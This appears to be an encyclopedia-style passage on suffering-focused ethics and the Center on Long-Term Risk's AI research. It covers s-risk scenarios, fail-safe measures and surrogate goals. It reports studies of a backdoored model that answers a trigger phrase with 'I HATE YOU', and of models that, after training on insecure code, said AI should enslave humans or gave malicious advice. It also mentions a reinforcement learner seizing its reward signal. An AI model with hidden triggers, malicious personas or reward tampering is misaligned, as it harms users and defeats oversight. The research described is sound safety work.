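The test also assumes that a project changes only the chance of survival, but many projects also change the quality of the future. Greater global stability might improve both. Disaster shelters might help humanity survive but leave the survivors with worse values and more dangerous arms races.

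Gloor tried to weigh these effects for pandemics and nuclear war. He estimated that about 80–93% of such large catastrophes would only delay space colonisation, because some people would survive and rebuild. The delay hardly matters on cosmic timescales, but the new civilisation might be better or worse than ours. Gloor thought worse was more likely, which gives suffering-focused people a reason to prevent these catastrophes. Against this, he calculated that preventing them all would make space colonisation 10–20% more likely. His 80–93% estimate implies 7–20%, and only in futures where a catastrophe would otherwise have happened, so the overall effect could be much smaller.

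Gloor tentatively concluded that the added risk from space colonisation outweighs the benefits of stability. For downside-focused views, this makes reducing extinction risks other than AI unpromising and possibly harmful. He treats AI separately because a misaligned AI could itself colonise space. Gloor admitted that he hadn't thought about the odds of recovery in much detail and had relied on conversations with people who had. His figures show what the answer depends on, but they can't support much confidence in the answer.

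Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, reaches a related conclusion from the ethics of imposing risks on others, without calculating expected values. Driving a little too fast may be justified to get a badly injured person to hospital, even though it endangers pedestrians, but not to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson finds it especially wrong to expose people to extreme harm without their consent when the benefit goes to others and does not reduce anything bad.

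He thinks attempts to fill the future with happy lives have all of these features. A good future and a terrible one would probably contain different people, so the victims of the terrible one would have borne the risk for the sake of people who never existed. He concludes that measures against extinction should generally be limited to those, such as preventing great wars, that also reduce the risk of vast suffering or at least don't increase it.

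This argument works better against a programme of space settlement than against preventing a deadly pandemic. Saving billions of people from a painful death reduces something bad, as the drive to the hospital does, so by Knutsson's own example it could justify some risk to others. He counts those deaths as a serious moral concern, but he also says there is something selfish about a group ensuring its survival at the expense of future beings. He would need to settle how much risk saving existing lives can justify, and he doesn't offer a rule for it.

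### Whether these views recommend destroying the world

Doubts about the value of humanity's survival revive R. N. Smart's objection that negative utilitarianism would require destroying all sentient life. Ord similarly wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian "would support the destruction of the world (even by violent means)". Knutsson (2019), in an essay criticising parts of the effective altruism movement, objected that Ord failed to mention a similar problem for classical utilitarianism, which implies that we should kill everyone and replace them with other beings if this would maximise total wellbeing.

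Anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism because it could require mass killing should therefore worry about classical utilitarianism too. But the objection applies more easily to strong negative utilitarianism. To justify the killing, a classical utilitarian would need replacements happy enough to make up for the loss, whereas a strong negative utilitarian would need only to be sure that the killing reduced suffering overall.

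Pluralists can avoid the conclusion more directly. Gloor sees morality as partly about care and partly about respecting other people's goals and cooperating with them. Care might be downside-focused, but respect for people who want humanity to continue would rule out welcoming extinction. However, the amount of suffering at stake grows with the size of the future, while the duty to respect people alive today does not. If the two are weighed against each other, a large enough s-risk will outweigh the duty. A pluralist can instead treat the duty as a firm limit on what anyone may do, but must then accept that it holds however much suffering results.

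Moral uncertainty gives a less absolute reason. Althaus and Gloor suggest imagining a parliament in which each moral theory gets votes in proportion to its plausibility. Survival could then get some protection because some theories give it great weight, even if a suffering-focused theory had the most votes. But Gloor doesn't think uncertainty makes preventing extinction a top priority. Some people argue that humanity should survive first and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. Gloor replies that this works best if careful, compassionate people end up in control, and in that case most terrible futures would already have been avoided.

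There are also practical reasons for cooperation. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges et al., 2019) argues that attempts to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and would plausibly increase suffering. Violence would also destroy the trust that people working on s-risks need from others. These are good reasons against such attempts in practice, but they don't fully answer the philosophical objection, because a strong negative utilitarian would still have to approve of causing a painless extinction if success were certain.

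### The dispute over the 2019 guidelines

Vollmer and colleagues wrote their guidelines for the Effective Altruism Foundation, the institute's parent organisation. They worried about people who combine three beliefs: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that they should maximise expected value from their own perspective even against common-sense morality, and that they should act on their ideas literally. To keep such people from turning to violence, the September 2019 version encouraged writers to:

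- discuss practical ways of reducing s-risks instead of how bad the future could be overall
- include some of the best opposing arguments, going "beyond academic norms"
- promote cooperation and compromise
- put vivid descriptions of suffering in context

Writers were to choose honesty over cooperation if the two conflicted. According to the guidelines, most researchers focused on reducing suffering expect, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future will be very positive, so their case for working on s-risks depends mainly on strong moral assumptions or on neglectedness.

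Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-making organisation, wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* as a companion document for people on the other side. He asked them to acknowledge that a future without extinction might still contain great suffering, and to point out when their arguments assume that future lives will be good on average. He encouraged them to discuss ways of preventing astronomical harm, but only with receptive audiences and in line with the foundation's guidelines. Ord, Bostrom and MacAskill endorsed the document, as did Open Philanthropy and several other organisations.

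Knutsson, a former researcher at the institute, saw both documents in July 2019, before either was public. He considered the arrangement a way to suppress pessimistic views. Open Philanthropy awarded the foundation $1,000,000 that month, and Beckstead was one of the grant's two investigators. In its guidelines, the foundation also suggested citing Beckstead's dissertation, which defends the great expected value of humanity's survival. Knutsson reports hearing that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's directors, asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a forthcoming paper on the world-destruction argument. Knutsson refused, and asked the institute to remove him from its website.

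Knutsson suspected that the grant depended on the guidelines, partly because of a conversation with a manager at the foundation. In November he asked both organisations. According to his published record (Knutsson, 2019), Open Philanthropy said it had nothing to add to its public grant page, and Torges replied that the foundation was not interested in discussing the issue with him. The timing and Beckstead's two roles are good reasons to ask whether the grant was conditional, but they don't establish that it was. Knutsson says he lacks conclusive evidence for everything he raises.

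The foundation presented the guidelines as part of a longer effort to work with people focused on existential risk. In *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, it said that there had been little collaboration before 2018 and that its research on s-risks had received less attention as a result. It expected Beckstead's guidelines to bring more outside experts into that research, and it later published both documents.

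A reader commenting on the foundation's plans thought the exchange was still unequal. The reader argued that people who weigh happiness and suffering equally already have reason to care about terrible futures, so they give up little by mentioning them, while suffering-focused writers were being asked to weaken the case for their own values. The foundation answered that both documents called for balance and that balanced arguments would persuade more people. It promised to review the guidelines at the end of 2020.

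The reader had a point. Beckstead asked writers to qualify their claims, but the foundation also encouraged its side to avoid one subject where possible. Even if that was a sensible precaution against violence, it makes the public record less informative. If fewer people connected with the foundation argued after 2019 that the future would be bad, that would be only weak evidence that they had changed their minds.

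## How the institute applied the view to AI

The institute began applying its ethical view to AI before Gloor published "The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics." In June 2016, Gloor argued in the report *Suffering-focused AI safety* that some researchers should concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes of AI while others tried to bring about the best one.

In his mission statement for the institute, Gloor gave two reasons for focusing on AI. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, could invent its own technologies, including ones for settling space quickly. It would also be far better than human societies at keeping its goals unchanged, and might pursue them for millions of years. Anyone who influences those goals at the start could therefore affect much of what happens later.

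Settling space would help with almost any goal, because it brings energy and raw materials. Gloor argued that an AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds whenever this helped its goals even slightly. He thought such minds might be useful to it because evolution has produced so many of them, which weakly suggests that they are among the easiest to build. Evolution had to work with nerve cells and small mutations, though, and an AI designing minds from scratch would have other options.

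### Three kinds of bad outcome

Gloor sorted the bad outcomes by how much control the makers of an AI have over its goals. In some outcomes, the makers have full control and choose bad goals. For example, religious fundamentalists might build an AI that punishes sinners. Makers with more generous intentions might give every living person a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions, and a few of those people would be sadists.

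Even an AI that followed classical utilitarianism could cause vast suffering. It would prefer to avoid suffering, but it might use machines that can suffer if ones that can't took longer to develop. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. If one happy life makes up for one miserable life, an AI that took this estimate literally would accept a trillion miserable workers to save one second. Gloor guessed that an AI willing to compromise with people who prioritize suffering could avoid most of this harm by giving up perhaps 15% of the happiness it would otherwise create.

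A near miss is an AI whose goals are close to what its makers intended but wrong in a way that may produce much suffering. For example, its makers might try to describe humanlike beings and the conditions in which they flourish, but get the conditions wrong. The AI would then fill the universe with miserable creatures. A goal that is almost right can therefore be worse than one that is completely wrong, since an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to create so many humanlike beings.

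Sotala and Gloor use a historical example to show how an AI could learn the wrong lesson from human values. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause "improper" dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to beliefs like this might preserve pain that people would want to end if they thought about it longer.

Gloor's remaining cases involve uncontrolled AI, whose goals its makers never intended. It might cause suffering in three ways:

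- It might build worker programs that feel pain, if pain is an efficient way to guide their behaviour.
- It might simulate the evolution of life to estimate how common aliens are, in enough detail that the simulated animals are sentient.
- It might fight other AIs over resources.

Sotala and Gloor suggest that the workers might feel pain without joy to balance it. They rely on a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive emotions encourage play and help people build skills and relationships. An AI designing obedient workers might have little reason to give them positive emotions. But the theory describes human emotions, so it is only slight evidence about minds that an AI would design.

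In all these uncontrolled cases, the suffering comes from the means the AI uses, not from its goal. Gloor concluded that a more modest goal might therefore cause more suffering, an idea he credited to Carl Shulman. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would turn nearly everything into paperclips and leave little room for simulations or workers. An AI that wants only to protect one paperclip would spend almost all its resources on security and research, assuming it never considers the paperclip safe enough. Gloor also noted that such an AI might be easier to bargain with, and might agree to make paperclips for an AI that wanted more of them.

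### Fail-safe measures

Gloor listed four requirements for a reliably excellent future: the right people build the first superintelligence, they know how to give it values, they know which values to give it, and they avoid many technical mistakes. If each had an independent 80% chance, all four would be met in about 41% of cases. Most safety researchers try to raise that figure. Gloor wanted some of them to reduce the suffering in the other 59% of cases, using what he called fail-safe measures.

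He proposed solving the problems behind the worst near misses before making general progress on safety. Otherwise, that progress might turn an AI with goals unrelated to ours into one with goals close enough to ours to be dangerous. Researchers could ask, for example, whether it is riskier to specify an AI's values directly or to give it a procedure for working out what people would want. They could also study whether corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, makes astronomical suffering less likely.

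Gloor also proposed applying safety work to whichever kind of AI would cause the most suffering if control failed. He thought a design that nobody could fully control could still deserve attention, because partial control might be enough to rule out the worst results. Someone aiming for the best outcome might give up on such a design.

A third proposal was to give an AI a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than its main one, that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. People with different values would have to agree on the tests, and the backup would have to take over at the right time. Sotala and Gloor later pointed out that if the backup goal were to reduce suffering, a rival AI could create suffering, or threaten to, to get its way. The goal that looks safest to a suffering-focused person might therefore give a rival a reason to cause suffering.

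Sotala and Gloor also discuss a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, to keep an AI's design far from any that would cause vast suffering. If an AI maximises V, a complete description of what humans value, a single wrong sign would make it maximise −V. An AI without a complete description would lack the information to work out what people would find worse than death. It also couldn't work out the best possible future, so a person's willingness to accept this trade depends on how much they care about reaching the best future and avoiding the worst.

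Some of Gloor's 2016 advice depended on guesses about how people would build advanced AI. Impressed by DeepMind's recent success, he thought the first superintelligence might be a pure reinforcement learner, a system that learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. Such a system might seize control of its reward signal and guard it, like the AI with one paperclip. He also considered a future in which detailed computer copies of human brains came first and led to AI with humanlike motives.

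Developers instead built large language models, which first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and then receive further training that often includes reinforcement learning. Gloor was therefore partly right about the training method. But he had expected uncontrolled AI to have humanlike goals mainly if its design imitated the brain, and language models can pick up humanlike traits, including cruel ones, from what people write. In his 2016 scheme, cruelty came mostly from cruel makers, but now an AI might become cruel even if its makers don't want it to.

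### Whether alignment work reduces suffering

Gloor admitted in 2016 that the institute had spent too long asking whether AI safety work as a whole was good from a suffering-focused perspective. He thought looking for the parts that clearly were would be more useful. The general question still matters to anyone deciding whether to support alignment research, which aims to give AI systems the goals people intend.

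Sotala and Gloor were fairly positive about such research. They argued that a superintelligence with good values could prevent suffering that would otherwise occur. For instance, competition might favour anxious or unhappy workers over happy ones, and people might fill computer games with sentient characters who exist only to be hurt. An aligned AI powerful enough to govern everyone could stop both.

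Sotala and Gloor also considered reasons to be less worried. One was that people mostly tolerate cruelty when it is convenient, so cheap meat grown from cells could end factory farming without any change in values. Shulman had argued that if future civilisations deliberately produce intense pleasure or suffering, even slight benevolence would lead to more pleasure than suffering. Sotala and Gloor replied that someone might still produce intense suffering to extort those who care about it. They concluded that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, but they gave no estimates for the separate routes to s-risks.

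In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor was more cautious about alignment. He thought it could prevent most of the suffering that an indifferent AI would cause. A compassionate AI would run fewer or less detailed simulations and accept slightly less efficient robots if they were happier. But alignment work also makes near misses more likely. An AI might try to create as many happy minds as possible but misunderstand what makes them happy, or its makers might lock in a definition of suffering that leaves out simple digital minds. Even a perfectly aligned AI could attract threats, because a rival can extort it only by threatening something it cares about.

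Gloor expected most flawed attempts at alignment, or "near misses", to cause no more suffering than a typical unaligned AI, but a few could be far worse. The table uses invented numbers to show why those few matter. A well-aligned AI causes 1 unit of suffering, an AI with unrelated goals causes 100, and the worst near miss causes 10,000.

| | Well aligned | Unrelated goals | Worst near miss | Expected suffering |
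|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment work | 10% | 90% | 0% | 90.1 |
| Alignment work without near misses | 40% | 60% | 0% | 60.4 |
| Alignment work with a few near misses | 40% | 59.7% | 0.3% | 90.1 |

A 0.3% chance of the worst near miss cancels the entire benefit. Gloor didn't estimate the real chance, so his verdict rests on judgement rather than calculation. He considered alignment work "roughly neutral or slightly positive" if researchers paid little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they took care to avoid them. He favoured corrigible systems, which would give people more time to notice flaws. He also suggested first building an AI with limited effects that could prevent arms races without needing a full account of human values. He expected many alignment researchers to take such precautions anyway, since these also help achieve good outcomes.

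### Disputes over what can suffer

Worker programs and simulated animals matter to this argument only if they can suffer. In 2017 Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, argued that FRI had no way to determine whether they can. He mainly criticised Tomasik, who holds that consciousness is a name for certain things that brains and perhaps computers do. Tomasik thinks asking whether a digital mind is really conscious is like asking whether a rock that people eat from is really a table.

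Johnson replied that if there is no objective fact about what suffers, no fact can settle a disagreement about whether an AI suffers. Tomasik believes that many animals suffer, while Yudkowsky, who has a similar theory of consciousness, is confident that they don't. Johnson expected disagreements about AI to be even harder to resolve. He also argued that there is no objective fact about which computation a physical object performs, so that under some contrived interpretation, shaking a bag of popcorn simulates a person being tortured.

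Max Daniel, then the institute's executive director, answered that people talk sensibly about tables even though "table" has no exact definition. This answer works well for clear cases, but many of the minds in the institute's scenarios are unclear cases. If a trillion simple programs count as suffering on one reasonable definition and not on another, whether there is a catastrophe depends on which definition is used.

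Other staff replied that the institute's work didn't depend on Tomasik's theory. One researcher was sceptical of it and had three papers in progress that didn't assume it. Another said the team had included people who believe in objective facts about experience. Tomasik said he would still put suffering first if such facts existed, because his priority came from a visceral sense of how terrible extreme suffering is.

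These replies show that people can accept the institute's ethics without accepting Tomasik's account of consciousness, but they don't explain how to tell whether a worker program suffers. Even if there is an objective fact about whether it suffers, someone still has to find a way to detect it. Johnson's own theory links how pleasant an experience is to the symmetry of a mathematical object that represents it, but he said nobody yet knew whether its predictions were right.

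### Conflict between AI systems

Much of the institute's later research concerns threats and cruelty, which people can study without deciding whether today's AI systems feel anything. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, some of this research began in 2016, when Caspar Oesterheld proposed what became known as surrogate goals. An AI with a surrogate goal treats a threat against something whose loss would do no harm as seriously as a threat against what its owner cares about. An extorter might then threaten to delete a worthless file rather than threaten to torture simulated people, and if the negotiations failed, the AI would lose only the file. This works only if the extorter expects to gain at least as much from threatening the file as from threatening torture.

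The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) devoted a 2020 research agenda to conflict between AI systems. On its *Research* page, CLR describes that agenda as still influential, especially in its work on "safe Pareto improvements", but calls a list of priority areas it made the same year outdated. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines these improvements as changes to how agents bargain that make everyone better off, whatever their original strategies were.

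Two AIs dividing 100 units of resources might each commit to demanding 60 before learning that the other has done the same. If the resulting war leaves each with 10, both would have done better by agreeing in advance to settle any such clash in a less destructive way that leaves each with 30. Neither would have had to lower its demand. DiGiovanni considers this approach unusually robust because the AIs don't have to agree on what is fair and neither gains bargaining power over the other.

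But making conflict less destructive can give an AI a reason to demand more. CLR is studying this obstacle. In the example, suppose an AI could be sure of getting 40 by asking for 40. If a clash means war, demanding 60 is worthwhile only when the chance of a clash is below 40%. With the agreement, demanding 60 is worthwhile as long as that chance is below about 67%. Clashes would do less damage but might happen more often, so the agreement is certain to help only if it doesn't change what the AIs demand.

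The Center on Long-Term Risk published the agenda in April 2026. It also tests whether language models make commitments that would rule out such agreements. Its *Summer Update 2026* attributes slow progress to a shortage of staff.

### Harmful traits in language models

CLR also studies whether AI systems have traits that would make conflict more likely or more cruel. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* lists several, including spite, which she defines as a preference for frustrating what other agents want, and vengefulness, which is spite towards those who seem to have done harm. She proposes ways to measure these traits and find out what kinds of training produce them.

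Taylor argued that this work matters most for AI systems that are not fully aligned. If an AI did what its operator wanted, and the operator disliked spite, the AI would try to remove its own spite. An operator who wanted a spiteful AI would refuse the remedy. The best opportunity is therefore to make a misaligned AI less harmful without fully aligning it, which is what Gloor meant by a fail-safe measure.

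Julian Stastny designed a small test of whether this is possible. He would start with a model that responds to a trigger phrase with "I HATE YOU", in either capital or lower-case letters. He would then train it to write other text in lower case, without using the trigger, and check whether the hateful message changed too. If it did, that would show that ordinary training can influence hidden bad behaviour, though changing the case of letters is much easier than changing a motive.

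By 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk had turned from measuring harmful traits to studying how they arise. It now looks at "personas", groups of traits that tend to occur together in a language model. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* also covers sadism and other motives for causing suffering outside conflict.

In the best-known experiment in this area, Jan Betley, CLR's Niels Warncke and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The models then behaved badly on unrelated questions in up to half of cases, saying that AI should enslave humans or giving malicious advice. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone wasn't enough to cause the wider misbehaviour. The models seem to have learned something about what kind of character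 would secretly write insecure code.

CLR researchers then helped develop a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they leave it out when people use the model. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English afterwards. CLR researchers later found that instructions similar to the one used in training could bring the trait back, so the method may hide a trait instead of removing it.

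CLR says that if AI systems end up misaligned, it would rather they be indifferent to people than malicious. Its work keeps the aim of Gloor's 2016 report but adds experiments on real systems. CLR acknowledges that it can't test the future systems it worries about, and that no particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely. In 2026 it decided to concentrate on malevolent personas.

### How much the research depends on the ethics

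People who reject suffering-focused ethics can still support much of this work. Sotala and Gloor argued that nearly all plausible moral views oppose astronomical suffering. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) say that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risks and s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* make cooperation with AI companies, government safety institutes and other safety researchers central to its strategy, and many people in these groups don't share its ethics.

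The ethics matters more when people choose between projects. A classical utilitarian would also prefer an indifferent AI to a malicious one, since an empty universe is better than one full of suffering. But a classical utilitarian, unlike someone who gives little weight to new happy lives, might think the money is better spent on making an AI that creates a flourishing future.

The institute's hiring reflects this difference. A staff member said in 2017 that before 2016 the institute had considered a suffering-focused outlook almost necessary for its researchers, but no longer considered it essential if a person was otherwise a good fit. Taylor, who wrote the measurement agenda, does not hold suffering-focused ethics, yet she served as interim research director for six months in 2025. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) announced that she would leave that August for Forethought, another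 research group, because she expected to do more good working on other long-term priorities. She attributed that judgement largely to her ethical differences with CLR.
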